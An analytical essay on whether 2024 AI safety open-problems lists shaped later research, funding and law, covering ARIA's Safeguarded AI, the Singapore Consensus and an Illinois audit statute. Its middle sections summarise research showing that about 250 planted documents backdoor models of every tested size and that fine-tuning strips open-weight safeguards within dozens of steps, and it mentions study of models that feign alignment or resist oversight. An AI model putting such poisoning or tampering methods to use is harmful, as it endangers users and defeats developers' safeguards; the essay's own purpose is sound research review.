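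*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out of a meeting in Singapore in April 2025. Its organisers wanted priorities that scientists from rival companies and countries could accept, so they worked from a common text instead of collecting scores:

1. A planning committee of eight, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese policy scholar Lan Xue, prepared a draft. They combined proposals from the International AI Safety Report with those in other research agendas, including both 2024 lists and documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.
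2. The committee sent the draft to everyone at the conference, more than 100 people from 11 countries.
3. The writers revised it several times in response to written comments and discussion in person, aiming for points of broad consensus.

The published account of this process mentions no vote or scoring. A topic became a priority if it appeared in the draft and was still there after the comments. This procedure is good at finding work that few people object to, but it leaves no record of how strongly people supported each topic. It also gave the committee a lot of influence, because the committee wrote the draft that everyone else responded to.

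The consensus document lists guaranteed safe AI among its research directions, but a reader can't tell from it how divided specialists are on the topic, which belongs to the area that most divided the IAPS respondents. Three of the eight committee members, Bengio, Russell and Max Tegmark, had signed *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. This doesn't show that they were responsible for the topic's inclusion, since a broad survey of the field would probably have included it anyway.

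The organisers added a useful test of their own, which is to look for "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that competitors would gain from sharing. They give the example of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but exchange information about safety. Methods for setting risk thresholds might pass this test, while a technique that also makes a model more useful might not. The test identifies research that rivals could do together, which may not be the research that would prevent the most harm.

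More than 100 people from 13 countries revised the document after a second meeting in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is more selective and singles out three priorities that had become critical over the previous year: growing misuse, the safety of models that anyone can download, and AI systems that resist or undermine oversight. It also adds society's ability to withstand failures as a separate subject, because attempts to prevent harm had often fallen short.

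A new section regroups the research into seven policy areas, such as cyberattacks, child safety and mental health, and gives the directions that experts consider most urgent in each. An official responsible for child safety can find the relevant work without reading about the other areas. The participants judge the science of child safety to be fairly mature and see the main obstacle as getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that are hard to remove, which Ziosi and colleagues would call a failure of implementation.

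The participants still don't rank the seven areas or estimate costs. But they include measures of how far AI is automating AI research, which is close to a subject the IAPS survey had to drop because too few people rated it. A conference can include a subject that a small survey misses, because one well-informed participant can raise it and persuade the others.

### How ecologists and doctors set priorities

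Researchers in other fields had run larger exercises of this kind for years. Sutherland and colleagues gathered 2,291 questions from 761 people through workshops, emails and discussions for *One Hundred Questions of Importance to the Conservation of Global Biological Diversity* (2009). Participants voted by email to shorten the list, then cut it to 100 at a two-day workshop. Organisers usually ask for questions that a research team could realistically answer, with factual answers that don't depend on value judgements. By that standard, the question in *Foundational Challenges* about whether governing bodies should try to moderate the pace of AI progress would need rewriting.

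In an earlier British exercise, *The Identification of 100 Ecological Questions of High Policy Relevance in the UK* (2006), representatives of policy organisations chose the final questions. They preferred broad questions, but scientists are usually better equipped to answer narrow ones, so the chosen questions had to be broken into smaller ones before research could begin. The 2024 lists have many questions that are narrow enough to start on, but policymakers had no comparable vote on which to include.

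The James Lind Alliance, a British organisation founded in 2004, brings patients, carers and clinicians together to choose priorities for medical research. A typical partnership, for example on asthma, works as follows:

1. An open survey asks patients, carers and clinicians what they want research to answer.
2. The organisers merge similar suggestions into summary questions and remove any that existing studies have already answered.
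3. A second survey reduces the remaining questions to a shortlist.
4. At a workshop, patients, carers and clinicians discuss the shortlist in small mixed groups, rank it, and then agree on a top ten.

Normally, researchers who don't treat patients have no vote, because their interests can differ from those of the people they are meant to help. *Patients', Clinicians' and the Research Communities' Priorities for Treatment Research* (Crowe et al., 2015) compared the treatments in these priority lists with those in registered trials. Drugs made up 18% of the treatments in the lists, 37% of those in non-commercial trials and 86% of those in commercial trials. The IAPS survey instead asked researchers to rate their own fields. Researchers probably know best what is tractable, but that gives them no special authority on which harms matter most. A survey could ask researchers about tractability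 and other people about which harms matter most.

Evaluations of these exercises suggest that carefully selecting questions doesn't guarantee that researchers will study them. In *Ten-Year Assessment of the 100 Priority Questions for Global Biodiversity Conservation*, Jucker and colleagues (2018) asked conservationists how relevant the 2009 questions were and counted the review articles on each one. Several questions that the conservationists considered highly relevant had received little attention, including some on freshwater ecosystems and on whether conservation measures work. The study had no comparison group of questions that narrowly missed the list, so it can't show whether being on the list attracted research to the questions that did receive attention.

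For *What Happens After James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, Staley and colleagues (2020) interviewed people involved in these medical partnerships. They found that a top ten's influence depended partly on what the organisers did after publishing it, such as promoting it to funders and working with researchers to turn broad priorities into specific studies. That work takes staff and money, but many partnerships had planned mainly for producing the list.

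## Whether researchers took up the questions

The evaluations from ecology and medicine did not settle whether a published list changes what researchers study. The AI lists are newer, but the first preprints appeared more than two years ago, which is long enough to look for uptake, meaning later work that someone can trace to a listed question. It can be hard to distinguish this from work that merely came afterwards.

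### What a citation can show

Two papers show that citation counts can be a very misleading measure of whether researchers took up a list's questions, even though they are the obvious measure and easy to collect from scholarly indexes.

A 2026 TMLR paper by Stephen Casper and 21 co-authors on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, cites *Foundational Challenges* as evidence that it is hard to remove knowledge a model has already learned. A citation index would count this the same as a citation in a dissertation written to answer one of the 214 questions. Casper and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both papers, so this is also partly a self-citation.

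The other is a 2025 study of poisoned training data, which directly addresses a question in *Foundational Challenges* and shares an author with that paper. The study doesn't cite the paper, so a citation index would not count it.

Citation counts are even harder to interpret because the papers have so many authors. *Foundational Challenges* has 42 authors. If each of them cited it in three later papers, with no papers in common, it would have 126 citations without anyone else citing it.

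Reading what a citation is for is slower but more informative. Three works from 2025 and 2026 that draw on the lists make a very small sample:

| Later work | What it took from the 2024 lists |
|---|---|
| The IAPS survey of specialists (2025) | Most of its initial research areas, largely from *Foundational Challenges* |
| The first Singapore Consensus (2025) | Proposals for its first draft, from both lists among other agendas |
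| Casper's paper on open-weight models (2026) | A finding, from *Foundational Challenges* |

Two of the three works draw questions from the lists, but both set research priorities themselves, and people who do that are the most likely to consult earlier lists. None of the three cites a list merely as general motivation or for a definition, though both are common reasons to cite a long survey. None reports an experiment to answer a listed question. Three works are too few to show how rare such experiments are, but following individual questions through later research gives a better idea.

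### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Developers train language models on text from the web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can plant documents that teach a model to misbehave, which is called data poisoning. The attacker usually wants to create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger phrase appears in its input.

In 2024, Anwar and colleagues found thin and somewhat contradictory evidence on how model size affects vulnerability to backdoors. In one study, larger models were more vulnerable to backdoors for a single task but less vulnerable to universal ones, which unlock harmful behaviour of any kind. In another, models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters hardly differed. Their Question 128 is how scale affects vulnerability at each stage of training, and whether the effect differs between narrow and general backdoors.

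Cost was the main obstacle to experiments on poisoning a large language model's initial training. Anwar and colleagues knew of no such experiment, and they estimated that training even the smallest Llama 2 model once would cost about $300,000. As a cheaper substitute, they suggested continuing a model's training from an intermediate version that its developers had published.

Souly, Rando and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, studied data poisoning in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). For the main experiment, they trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at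 every model size.

Earlier researchers had assumed an attacker would need a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words), so one can calculate how many documents that share would have required.

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Documents needed at 0.1% | Documents that were enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,000 | 250 |
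| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 24,000 | 250 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,000 | 250 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 250 |

For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because the number of documents needed stays about the same while developers collect more text, which gives an attacker more places to plant them. This seems right as long as developers don't also get better at filtering what they collect.

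They also resumed training Pythia, an openly published family of models, from a halfway point. This time the backdoor made the model switch from English to German, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. The same was true of fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw model into an assistant, where increasing the harmless data a hundredfold made little difference.

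The answer to question 128 is still incomplete. Both backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted during initial training were simple and narrow. In the fine-tuning experiments they tried a more general backdoor, which made a model comply with harmful requests, but they varied the amount of data and not the size of the model. The study therefore doesn't show whether size affects general backdoors differently. Further training on clean text weakened the German backdoor, and they didn't test whether any backdoor from initial training would survive the safety training that companies carry out afterwards. The largest commercial models are also far bigger than 13 billion parameters.

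The link to *Foundational Challenges* is through people. Javier Rando, one of its 14 major contributors, designed and ran the main experiment with advice from Nicholas Carlini, who had discussed the list with Anwar and colleagues when it was an outline. But the idea that the number of documents might be what matters came from experiments by Ed Chapman and Xander Davies, neither of whom signed the list. Souly and colleagues credit Bowen and colleagues with earlier work in 2024 on model size and poisoning.

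Rando had already published on poisoning before the list came out, and Anwar and colleagues cite that work in the same passage. The question and the study most likely both came from research already under way, and the study would probably have happened without the list. Something similar may be true of *PoisonBench*, a 2024 set of tests for poisoning at the stage where models learn from human preferences. David Krueger and Philip Torr coauthored both *PoisonBench* and *Foundational Challenges*. Researchers tend to list the problems they are already working on, so an author's later work is weak evidence that the list influenced anybody.

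### Whether scale improves reasoning

Question 41 is whether the general reasoning abilities of language models reliably improve with scale, and whether researchers could find a formula to predict the improvement. In early 2024, larger models showed signs of reasoning better, but Anwar and colleagues didn't consider these signs conclusive. Some models' training data probably included the test problems. Developers had also trained models specifically on mathematics, so progress on word problems might not reflect reasoning in general. Anwar and colleagues said a convincing negative answer would be as valuable as a positive one.

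OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, nine days after TMLR announced the paper's certifications. A reasoning model writes a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, and developers train it with reinforcement learning to reward the steps that lead to correct answers. Such models improve when developers train them more in this way and when users let them write for longer.

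This made the word "scale" ambiguous. Anwar and colleagues had mainly compared larger models with smaller ones. A model does roughly two calculations per parameter for each token it writes, so one with a trillion parameters that answers in 100 tokens does about 2 × 10¹⁴ calculations. A model with 10 billion parameters, a hundredth of the size, does the same number if it writes 10,000 tokens, and it may do better on a problem that takes many steps. Someone who plotted reasoning scores against model size in 2024 would have left out the amount of computation used per answer, which soon became very important.

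Two questions in *Foundational Challenges* have lasted better. Question 45 is whether training on written-out reasoning improves a model's reasoning robustly, including on unfamiliar kinds of problem. Question 46 is about the computational limits of transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) when they can use intermediate steps.

Anwar and colleagues had good theoretical reasons for including question 46. A transformer that must answer in a single pass can't solve some fairly simple problems, such as determining whether any route connects two stations on an arbitrarily large rail map. If it can write down intermediate results, it can keep track of the stations it has already reached. With enough steps, a transformer can in principle solve every problem in the class computer scientists call polynomial time, which covers most of what they consider practical to compute.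 Anwar and colleagues also warned that a network may be able to represent a method without being able to learn it. Developers of reasoning models have since shown that training can get a network to use the steps well, though this doesn't settle what the limits are.

The second half of question 41 is still open in a broader form. Casper writes that a usable theory of which abilities will emerge in advanced models "remains elusive". He also cites a 2025 experiment in which a small amount of extra training, together with longer reasoning, raised a model's performance well above the level its developers had advertised. This may matter more for safety than the original question, because a tester who measures what a model can do with a short answer may badly underestimate what it can do with a long one.

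*Foundational Challenges* almost certainly did not influence the development of the first reasoning models. OpenAI must have begun work on o1 before the preprint came out in April 2024, and every large developer had a commercial reason to improve reasoning. At most, the list could have influenced academics who studied such models afterwards.

### Where the chips are

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists how to verify the location of AI chips as question 49 and how to make location checks on the chip resist false satellite signals as question 50. The leading idea was to measure how long a chip takes to reply to a server in a known place.

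Reuel and colleagues also describe ways to check that a large group of chips is still together. An inspector could give the group a computing task that it could finish on time only if all the chips worked at once. If a task takes 1,000 chips one minute, and the owner has secretly sold 900 of them, the remaining 100 will need about ten minutes. The task would have to require constant communication between the chips, because otherwise the owner could send parts of it to the buyers. Another idea is to identify each chip by tiny random variations from its manufacture.

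Since then, US policymakers and Nvidia have taken up location checks. In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification for AI chips subject to export controls. In its AI Action Plan that July, the White House recommended exploring such checks. In December Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software to estimate which country a chip was in, partly from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Installation would be optional for customers.

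This partly answers question 49 for an honest owner, such as a cloud company that wants to prove to customers that their data has stayed in the country. It is much less useful against smuggling, since a smuggler won't install optional software. Question 50 matters less if the check relies on timing, because there is then no satellite signal to fake.

These developments can't be credited to the governance list. Reuel and colleagues attribute the timing method to earlier publications by Onni Aarne, one of their co-authors, and others. The US government had wanted better enforcement since it introduced the export controls in 2022, and reports of smuggling kept up the pressure, so somebody would probably have built a location check without the list. The list may have helped some engineers find the problem, but engineers at chip companies have no reason to record where an idea came from, so this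 kind of uptake could have happened without leaving any evidence.

### Models that resist harmful modification

Question 89 is how to make a model resist fine-tuning for malicious purposes while still allowing harmless fine-tuning. It matters most for open-weight models, because users can fine-tune them privately and the developer can't recall them once they are released. A good answer would make it safer to release such models, which are valuable to researchers and small companies.

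In 2024 Reuel and colleagues described several new techniques, some of which aimed to make harmful retraining prohibitively expensive and others to stop a model from learning from harmful examples at all. It was an open question whether any of them were robust.

Two years later, the results are mostly discouraging. Casper and his co-authors report that attackers can undo the usual safety training within dozens of steps of further training. Developers of stronger defences often claim their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but when other researchers attack them, even the best fail after several hundred steps.

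The gap may be smaller than it sounds, because a step normally uses many examples. With 32 examples per step, 300 steps would use 9,600 examples. The 2026 paper notes that researchers measure attacks in tokens, steps, computing power or effort, which makes it hard to tell how much of the disagreement is real.

The most promising approach has been to filter dangerous material out of the training text so that the model never learns it. In a 2025 study led by Kyle O'Brien, the second author of the 2026 paper, filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training and greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological threats. It also removed many harmless documents. Filtered models have resisted thousands of steps of harmful retraining. But OpenAI found a version of filtering ineffective on its open model, gpt-oss, and a filtered model can still answer a dangerous question if given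 a textbook that contains the answer.

Even thousands of retraining steps may not be much of a barrier. Casper and his co-authors point out that such an attack might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They believe enough retraining will defeat any model's safeguards, so defenders can only hope to make the attack a serious burden. Obtaining the right training data may be harder for an attacker, but nobody knows how much of an obstacle that is.

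Developers have reported little progress. The 2026 paper covers the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open language models of 2025, along with several image and video generators that people have used for deepfakes. None of the reports mentions training a model to resist tampering. Only OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss describes attempts to retrain the model for harm as a test before release. Some companies may have done such work without reporting it. The reports date from October 2025 or earlier, so developers may have made progress since then.

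Question 89 has close successors among the 16 problems on the 2026 list. One is how to make a model's lack of knowledge about a dangerous subject harder to reverse, and another is how to stop a model from using harmful information it looks up. A third is which kinds of modification testers should try when estimating the worst case. Most research has covered only fine-tuning, but people can also weaken a model's safeguards by deleting parts of the model or merging it with another.

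The new list doesn't cite the governance paper, and it bases its categories partly on four other documents about open-weight models. However, Casper and Bengio co-wrote both lists, and Anka Reuel commented on drafts of the new one. Experiments on resistant models had begun before 2024, and the release of increasingly capable open models gave researchers good reason to continue.

Researchers may have taken up the name "technical AI governance" more readily than the questions, though the evidence is slight. Reuel and colleagues cite two 2024 papers by Domenic Rosati and others on this problem. In 2025 Rosati and several colleagues presented another defence at a workshop on technical AI governance at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Rosati was already working on the problem before the list appeared. But Reuel and colleagues had set out to introduce technical AI governance as a field,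 and a year later researchers in it had a place at ICML to present such work.

### Whether the lists have gone out of date

Critics can object that open-problems papers soon go out of date, because the field moves quickly and somebody at a company with far more computing power may answer a student's question before she does. Defenders can reply that a well-posed question is still useful after the systems that prompted it have been replaced.

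The objection is strongest against the background sections. In 2024 *Foundational Challenges* stated that nobody had poisoned the initial training of a large language model and that the cost made such research very difficult. Both statements were misleading within two years. The paper's account of reasoning predates the models most people now associate with the subject. A student who relied on either passage in 2026 would waste some time.

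The questions have done better, though unevenly. The poisoning study answered part of question 128. But in the background to that question, Anwar and colleagues had encouraged researchers to find out what percentage of poisoned data an attack requires, and the study's main finding is that a percentage is the wrong measure. A researcher who measured the percentage at a single model size would have obtained a correct figure that didn't apply to any other size. Question 128 itself is still sound because it doesn't specify how to measure the attack.

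The two chip questions differ in the same way. Question 49 is about the goal of knowing where a chip is, which will matter for as long as governments restrict where chips can go. Question 50 is about defending one method, so it will matter much less if engineers choose another. Question 41 lasted less well because its key term came to have several meanings.

Other governance questions also reappear on the 2026 list. In 2024 Reuel and colleagues discussed how to split a model between several parties so that none of them could run it alone, and how much it would cost one party to reconstruct the rest. In 2026 that cost was still poorly understood for large models. Reuel and colleagues also considered keeping a model encrypted while it runs, which slowed it down about a hundredfold. Casper reports that current methods only handle models with tens of millions of parameters, far too few for a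 modern chatbot. He helped write both lists, but the technical limits he cites come from other people's experiments.

The reply is partly right, but a question can also last because nobody could tell whether it had been answered. "How can AI be made safe?" will remain open after every present system is gone, but it is no use to a student. Question 89 is slightly weak in this way because it doesn't specify how much resistance is enough. A defence that makes an attack take an hour longer would technically answer it but be useless in practice. The question would be better if it specified an attacker's budget, such as $10,000 and a month's work, though somebody would have to revise the figure as computing became cheaper.

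A few questions out of 315 can't show how the rest have aged, especially when they are on subjects where there was something to report. They also include none of the 83 sociotechnical questions in *Foundational Challenges*, which may go out of date more slowly. For example, whether AI developers should need licences doesn't depend much on which model is newest. Judging by the questions on poisoning, reasoning, chips and tampering, a student who opens either list today should start from the question and check everything written around it against later work, beginning with the authors' own.

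## Influence on funders and governments

Most research on open problems needs money, and some answers matter only if a government uses them. A paper can persuade a funder to start a programme. A programme can also bring together researchers who then write a paper, or the same few people can be responsible for both. In each case, a paper and a programme appear on the same subject at about the same time, so dates, names and acknowledgements are needed to tell the cases apart.

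### Which came first at ARIA

David Dalrymple was already directing the Safeguarded AI programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) when he co-led *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. ARIA committed £59 million to the programme over four years, but that commitment alone is not evidence that the paper attracted funding for its agenda.

The programme's plan came first. Dalrymple (2024) set it out in *Safeguarded AI*, which ARIA calls a programme thesis. ARIA dates the first version to February 2024, but Heitzig (2024), in *ARIA's Programme on Safeguarded AI*, told a mailing list on 31 January that the agency had just published it.

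| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Governments and researchers meet at the Bletchley summit on AI safety |
| January or February 2024 | ARIA publishes the programme thesis |
| May 2024 | The preprint of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* appears |
| Mid-2024 | The programme gets under way |
| November 2025 | ARIA explains why it cancelled the machine-learning part |
| May 2026 | ARIA publishes a new thesis |
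| September 2026 | ARIA opens a rolling call on cybersecurity |
| End of 2027 | The programme is due to finish |

ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), which announces the programme's launch, is dated 12 November 2024, six months after the paper, but that is probably the date of a later republication. The page describes the first call, worth £3.5 million, as open, and ARIA's *Backed by £59m, this programme aims to develop the safety standards* gives 10 July as the date applicants to that call would receive a decision.

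ARIA's thesis already contained the paper's three-part design. Dalrymple and colleagues cite the thesis as one of seven earlier agendas. Other people wrote the remaining six, so the paper drew on more than ARIA's plan.

In the paper's acknowledgements, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Dalrymple thank the UK AI Safety Institute for hosting the Bletchley summit, a government meeting where they discovered how similar their agendas were. They call this "a key causal factor in this paper's creation". Nora Ammann, who coordinated the paper with Ben Goldhaber, had also helped to run the ARIA programme since before it began.

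The paper may have helped the programme later. Ammann's new thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, lists it among 17 works that "motivate, ground, or extend the programme's thinking". The paper can't have motivated the original thesis, but it showed that Bengio and Russell supported an approach that, according to Dalrymple, people commonly considered impossible or impracticable. Their support could have attracted applicants, though ARIA doesn't say it did.

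### What became of the programme

Dalrymple originally divided the work into three parts, each meant to answer an objection. The first would build tools for writing models and checking proofs, to answer people who thought nobody could specify safety in the real world. The second would use machine learning to train systems that provably met a specification, to answer critics who expected such systems to be uncompetitive. The third would apply these systems to real tasks, such as balancing an electricity grid, to answer doubts that anyone would adopt them.

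He hoped for at least one convincing demonstration and, in the best case, a worldwide scientific consensus. He modelled the choice facing rival developers as a game. Under his assumptions, agreeing to follow the safe route could be a Nash equilibrium if the route took less than 15 years and earned more than 5% of what unrestricted AI would be worth in the meantime. In that equilibrium, no developer would gain by breaking the agreement alone.

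By late 2025 ARIA had abandoned the second part. It had set aside £18 million for it, about 30% of the budget, and planned to give the money to a single non-profit organisation after paying up to five teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that the last four or five leading models had all exceeded his expectations, so many of the abilities the money was meant to develop would probably arrive anyway. He had thought it more likely than not that no team would win, but he hadn't considered cancelling the competition until ARIA's chief technology officer suggested it.

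ARIA then dropped a planned call for applications to physical systems. On its *Safeguarded AI* web page, the agency explains that it had assumed high-risk AI might not become openly available, and that rapid progress had proved this wrong. Existing projects could finish, including one whose team had interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In the new thesis, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on the original plan had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead.

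The £18 million went to the tools, which will first be used for cybersecurity. In September 2026, ARIA opened a call on an updated version of its *Safeguarded AI*, asking teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each result. The first deadline for proposals is 31 October.

This is the part of the agenda that depends least on modelling people, diseases or economies, and even Zac Hatfield-Dodds had seen value in it. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to its critics. Ammann still lists epidemics, climate and power grids as possible applications. Measurements of new models and a conversation inside the agency led ARIA to redirect nearly a third of the money, though the position paper's argument had not changed.

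### Funders who wrote their own lists

ARIA promised applicants to its first call an initial list of problems, which it drafted itself. Two other funders also wrote new lists.

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, offered roughly $40 million over five months for technical work in 21 areas. It says in *A Call for AI Safety Research* that it generated the list "in consultation with our technical advisors", a description that mentions no published agenda. Some subjects in *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP*, such as bypassing a model's safeguards, planting backdoors and removing dangerous knowledge, also appear in the 2024 papers. But many researchers were already working on these, so the overlap is weak evidence that anyone consulted the papers.

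The call also ranked its topics, which neither of the 2024 lists did. A funder can do this easily because it only has to follow its own priorities. Open Philanthropy (2025) starred its favourites, including experiments on models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. It put a dagger beside areas where proposals would face a high bar, and advised undecided applicants to avoid them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) funds research through its Alignment Project. AISI's description of one research area, *Learning Theory*, is much like a chapter of an open-problems paper. For each topic, AISI explains the problem and why it matters, then lists established questions separately from new ones on which it knows of no earlier work. The established questions include why some training settings work better than others, and the new ones include how quickly a model forgets its safety constraints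 during further training and whether that rate has a provable upper limit. In the sections on training, generalisation and human oversight, AISI cites dozens of papers but none of the three from 2024.

AISI also asks for work on the two areas that ranked last in the IAPS survey, both about the theory of how models learn. It argues that a good theory could help developers see that a model was about to acquire harmful tendencies while they could still intervene. A public funder may also reasonably prefer work that others neglect.

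Funders have practical reasons to start a new list. Divided equally, $40 million would provide about $1.9 million for each of 21 areas, enough for a small research group, but only about $127,000 for each of the 315 questions in the two compendia. Funders also need topics that their own staff and advisers know well enough to judge proposals. Those advisers may well have read *Foundational Challenges* and borrowed from it, but funders would seldom mention that in a funding call.

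### A name for grants, teams and events

The phrase "technical AI governance" is easier to find in use than any particular question from the paper. It gave the 2025 ICML workshop its name, and it is one of six subject areas, alongside law and international governance, in a separate Open Philanthropy call described in *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI Governance and Policy RFP*. Training and mentorship programmes are also eligible, so the funder could support a technical AI governance fellowship.

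Organisations also use the term "technical AI governance" for teams. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, lists its work with governments under that heading in *Global Policy*. On 30 May 2025 Ben Bucknall, who co-led the governance paper, gave the talk *An Overview of Technical AI Governance* at an event on the subject. He said he imagined most of the audience had some idea of the topic, given that they were there.

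The term "technical AI governance" has become looser as more people use it. The first publication Apollo features under that heading is a guide to the risk of losing control of AI. It draws on a literature review and offers policymakers definitions and ways to prepare. The guide is useful, but it isn't obviously technical in the sense used by "Open Problems in Technical AI Governance". A broad label helps people find colleagues, but it makes it harder for a funder to know what a grant will pay for.

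Only the talk is certainly connected to the paper, because Bucknall presented the paper's own grid of capacities and targets in it. The evidence for the grants and the Apollo team is that they use the same phrase as the paper, which is a fairly natural one for technical work on AI governance. The paper probably helped make the phrase standard, but people could have arrived at it separately.

### The policy brief two years on

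Reuel and colleagues made four recommendations to governments in the brief attached to their paper. Something resembling three of them has happened.

Reuel and colleagues' first request was for funding distributed through open calls. Open Philanthropy's governance call offers this, but with private money. Its $40 million call was for work on making AI systems safer, which they treat as a different subject unless the work supports governance. Most of ARIA's funding is outside their subject for the same reason, although tools for checking software could be useful to regulators.

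They also wanted policymakers to work closely with technical experts. California did so for *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which a state working group published in June 2025. The contributors included Anka Reuel, the governance paper's other leader, and Deborah Raji, the critic of the 2016 list. But more than half of the other named contributors were at Stanford, as Reuel was, so the working group could easily have found her without reading the brief.

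The recommendation was for AI safety institutes to research technical AI governance as well as test models. AISI has expanded beyond testing, but its Alignment Project is mainly about making AI systems behave as intended, which is a separate field from technical AI governance, though a neighbouring one.

The brief's remaining recommendation was for AI summits, the G7 and the United Nations to pay the subject more attention, and there is no clear sign that it had this effect. The Singapore Consensus drew on the governance paper, but it came from a conference of researchers.

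None of these developments can be traced to the brief. Its advice was general enough that some of what it recommended was likely to happen within two years even if nobody read it. Reuel and Bucknall had also made two of the same points elsewhere. *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance*, a 2024 position paper by Reuel, Soder and colleagues, called for targeted research and closer collaboration with policymakers. An official who took this advice could have got it from either paper, or from the 2018 report on malicious uses.

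### Illinois requires outside audits

It is easier to check what became of third-party auditing, because readers can look up whether a law requires it. On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers. Illinois is the first to require them to hire an independent auditor every year.

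According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the audit requirement covers companies that develop the most advanced models and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Audits begin on 1 January 2028, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings.

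Auditors will mainly compare a company's conduct with its own promises. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes how a developer publishes a framework for managing catastrophic risks and an auditor then confirms whether the developer followed it. Suppose one company promises ten safety tests and carries out nine, while another promises two and carries out both. The second would pass and the first might not, although the first did more testing. The law will make companies' promises more reliable, but it won't necessarily lead companies to promise more.

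Illinois went much further than *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020), which recommended only a task force to research auditing. Some of the problems the task force was meant to consider remain. A developer that hires its own auditor presumably also pays the fee, so the auditor has a reason to keep the developer happy even if it owns no shares in it. The law calls for audits that follow generally accepted standards and best practices, but it is uncertain how far AI auditors will agree on these by 2028. They may also have to work out how to verify that the audited model is the one customers use, which is question 63 in the governance paper. Researchers have about 18 months from the law's signing to help with that.

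No known document links the Illinois law to the 2020 report. Lawyers writing about the law point to other legislation. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* traces much of it to the California and New York laws. Cooley (2026) compares the audits with requirements in the European Union's Digital Services Act and in a South Carolina law on online services for children.

The closest precedent is an audit requirement in New York. The NYU centre reports that the state initially passed it, then removed it after months of negotiations in which industry had a lot of influence. Illinois also faced heavy lobbying, though not from Anthropic or OpenAI. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI had endorsed the three states' shared framework as the basis for a national standard. The lack of opposition from two of the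 largest developers probably helped the bill more than a report from 2020 could have.

The 2020 report does, however, have a link to the Illinois bill through its first author, Miles Brundage. In *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a non-profit that supported the bill, complains that AI companies "grade their own homework". He expects developers to use the big accounting firms, but says they might also turn to smaller research organisations such as METR, Transluce and Averi. Brundage founded Averi, so he was still working on audits six years after the report. This makes it more plausible that the report's ideas reached people in Illinois, but it doesn't show that any legislator read it.

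### How lists and reports reach policy

Open-problems papers probably reach policy mainly through researchers and funders, and recommendation reports mainly through officials. Researchers can find something to work on in an open-problems paper, while an official who needs a policy by next month can do more with a recommendation report. If this is right, the influence of open-problems papers should show up in citations, grant topics and workshop names, and that of recommendation reports in bills, hearings and consultation papers.

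The records partly support the claim that the 2024 lists of open problems influenced funders and governments. The IAPS survey and the Singapore Consensus both name the lists as sources, and both advise people who fund or direct research. But this advice is only a step towards a funding decision. Open Philanthropy's account of its own list doesn't credit the 2024 papers, and neither do the parts of AISI's agenda on training and oversight.

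The claim about reports has less support, since the best example of a recommendation becoming law has no known connection to the report. But the missing citation is weaker evidence against influence here than it is for AISI, which cites dozens of papers and would be expected to cite one that had shaped its questions. A legislator who got the idea of audits from a report would have no reason to name it in the bill, since statutes have no bibliographies. Finding out whether the report influenced SB 315 would require searching the hearing records and interviewing the people who drafted the bill.

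The best-documented connections are through individuals, namely Dalrymple and Ammann at ARIA and Reuel in California. Their roles don't show that their papers had any influence, because a government that hires or consults experts gets their ideas whether or not they have published them. The only explicit causal claim concerns Bletchley, where a government influenced a paper.
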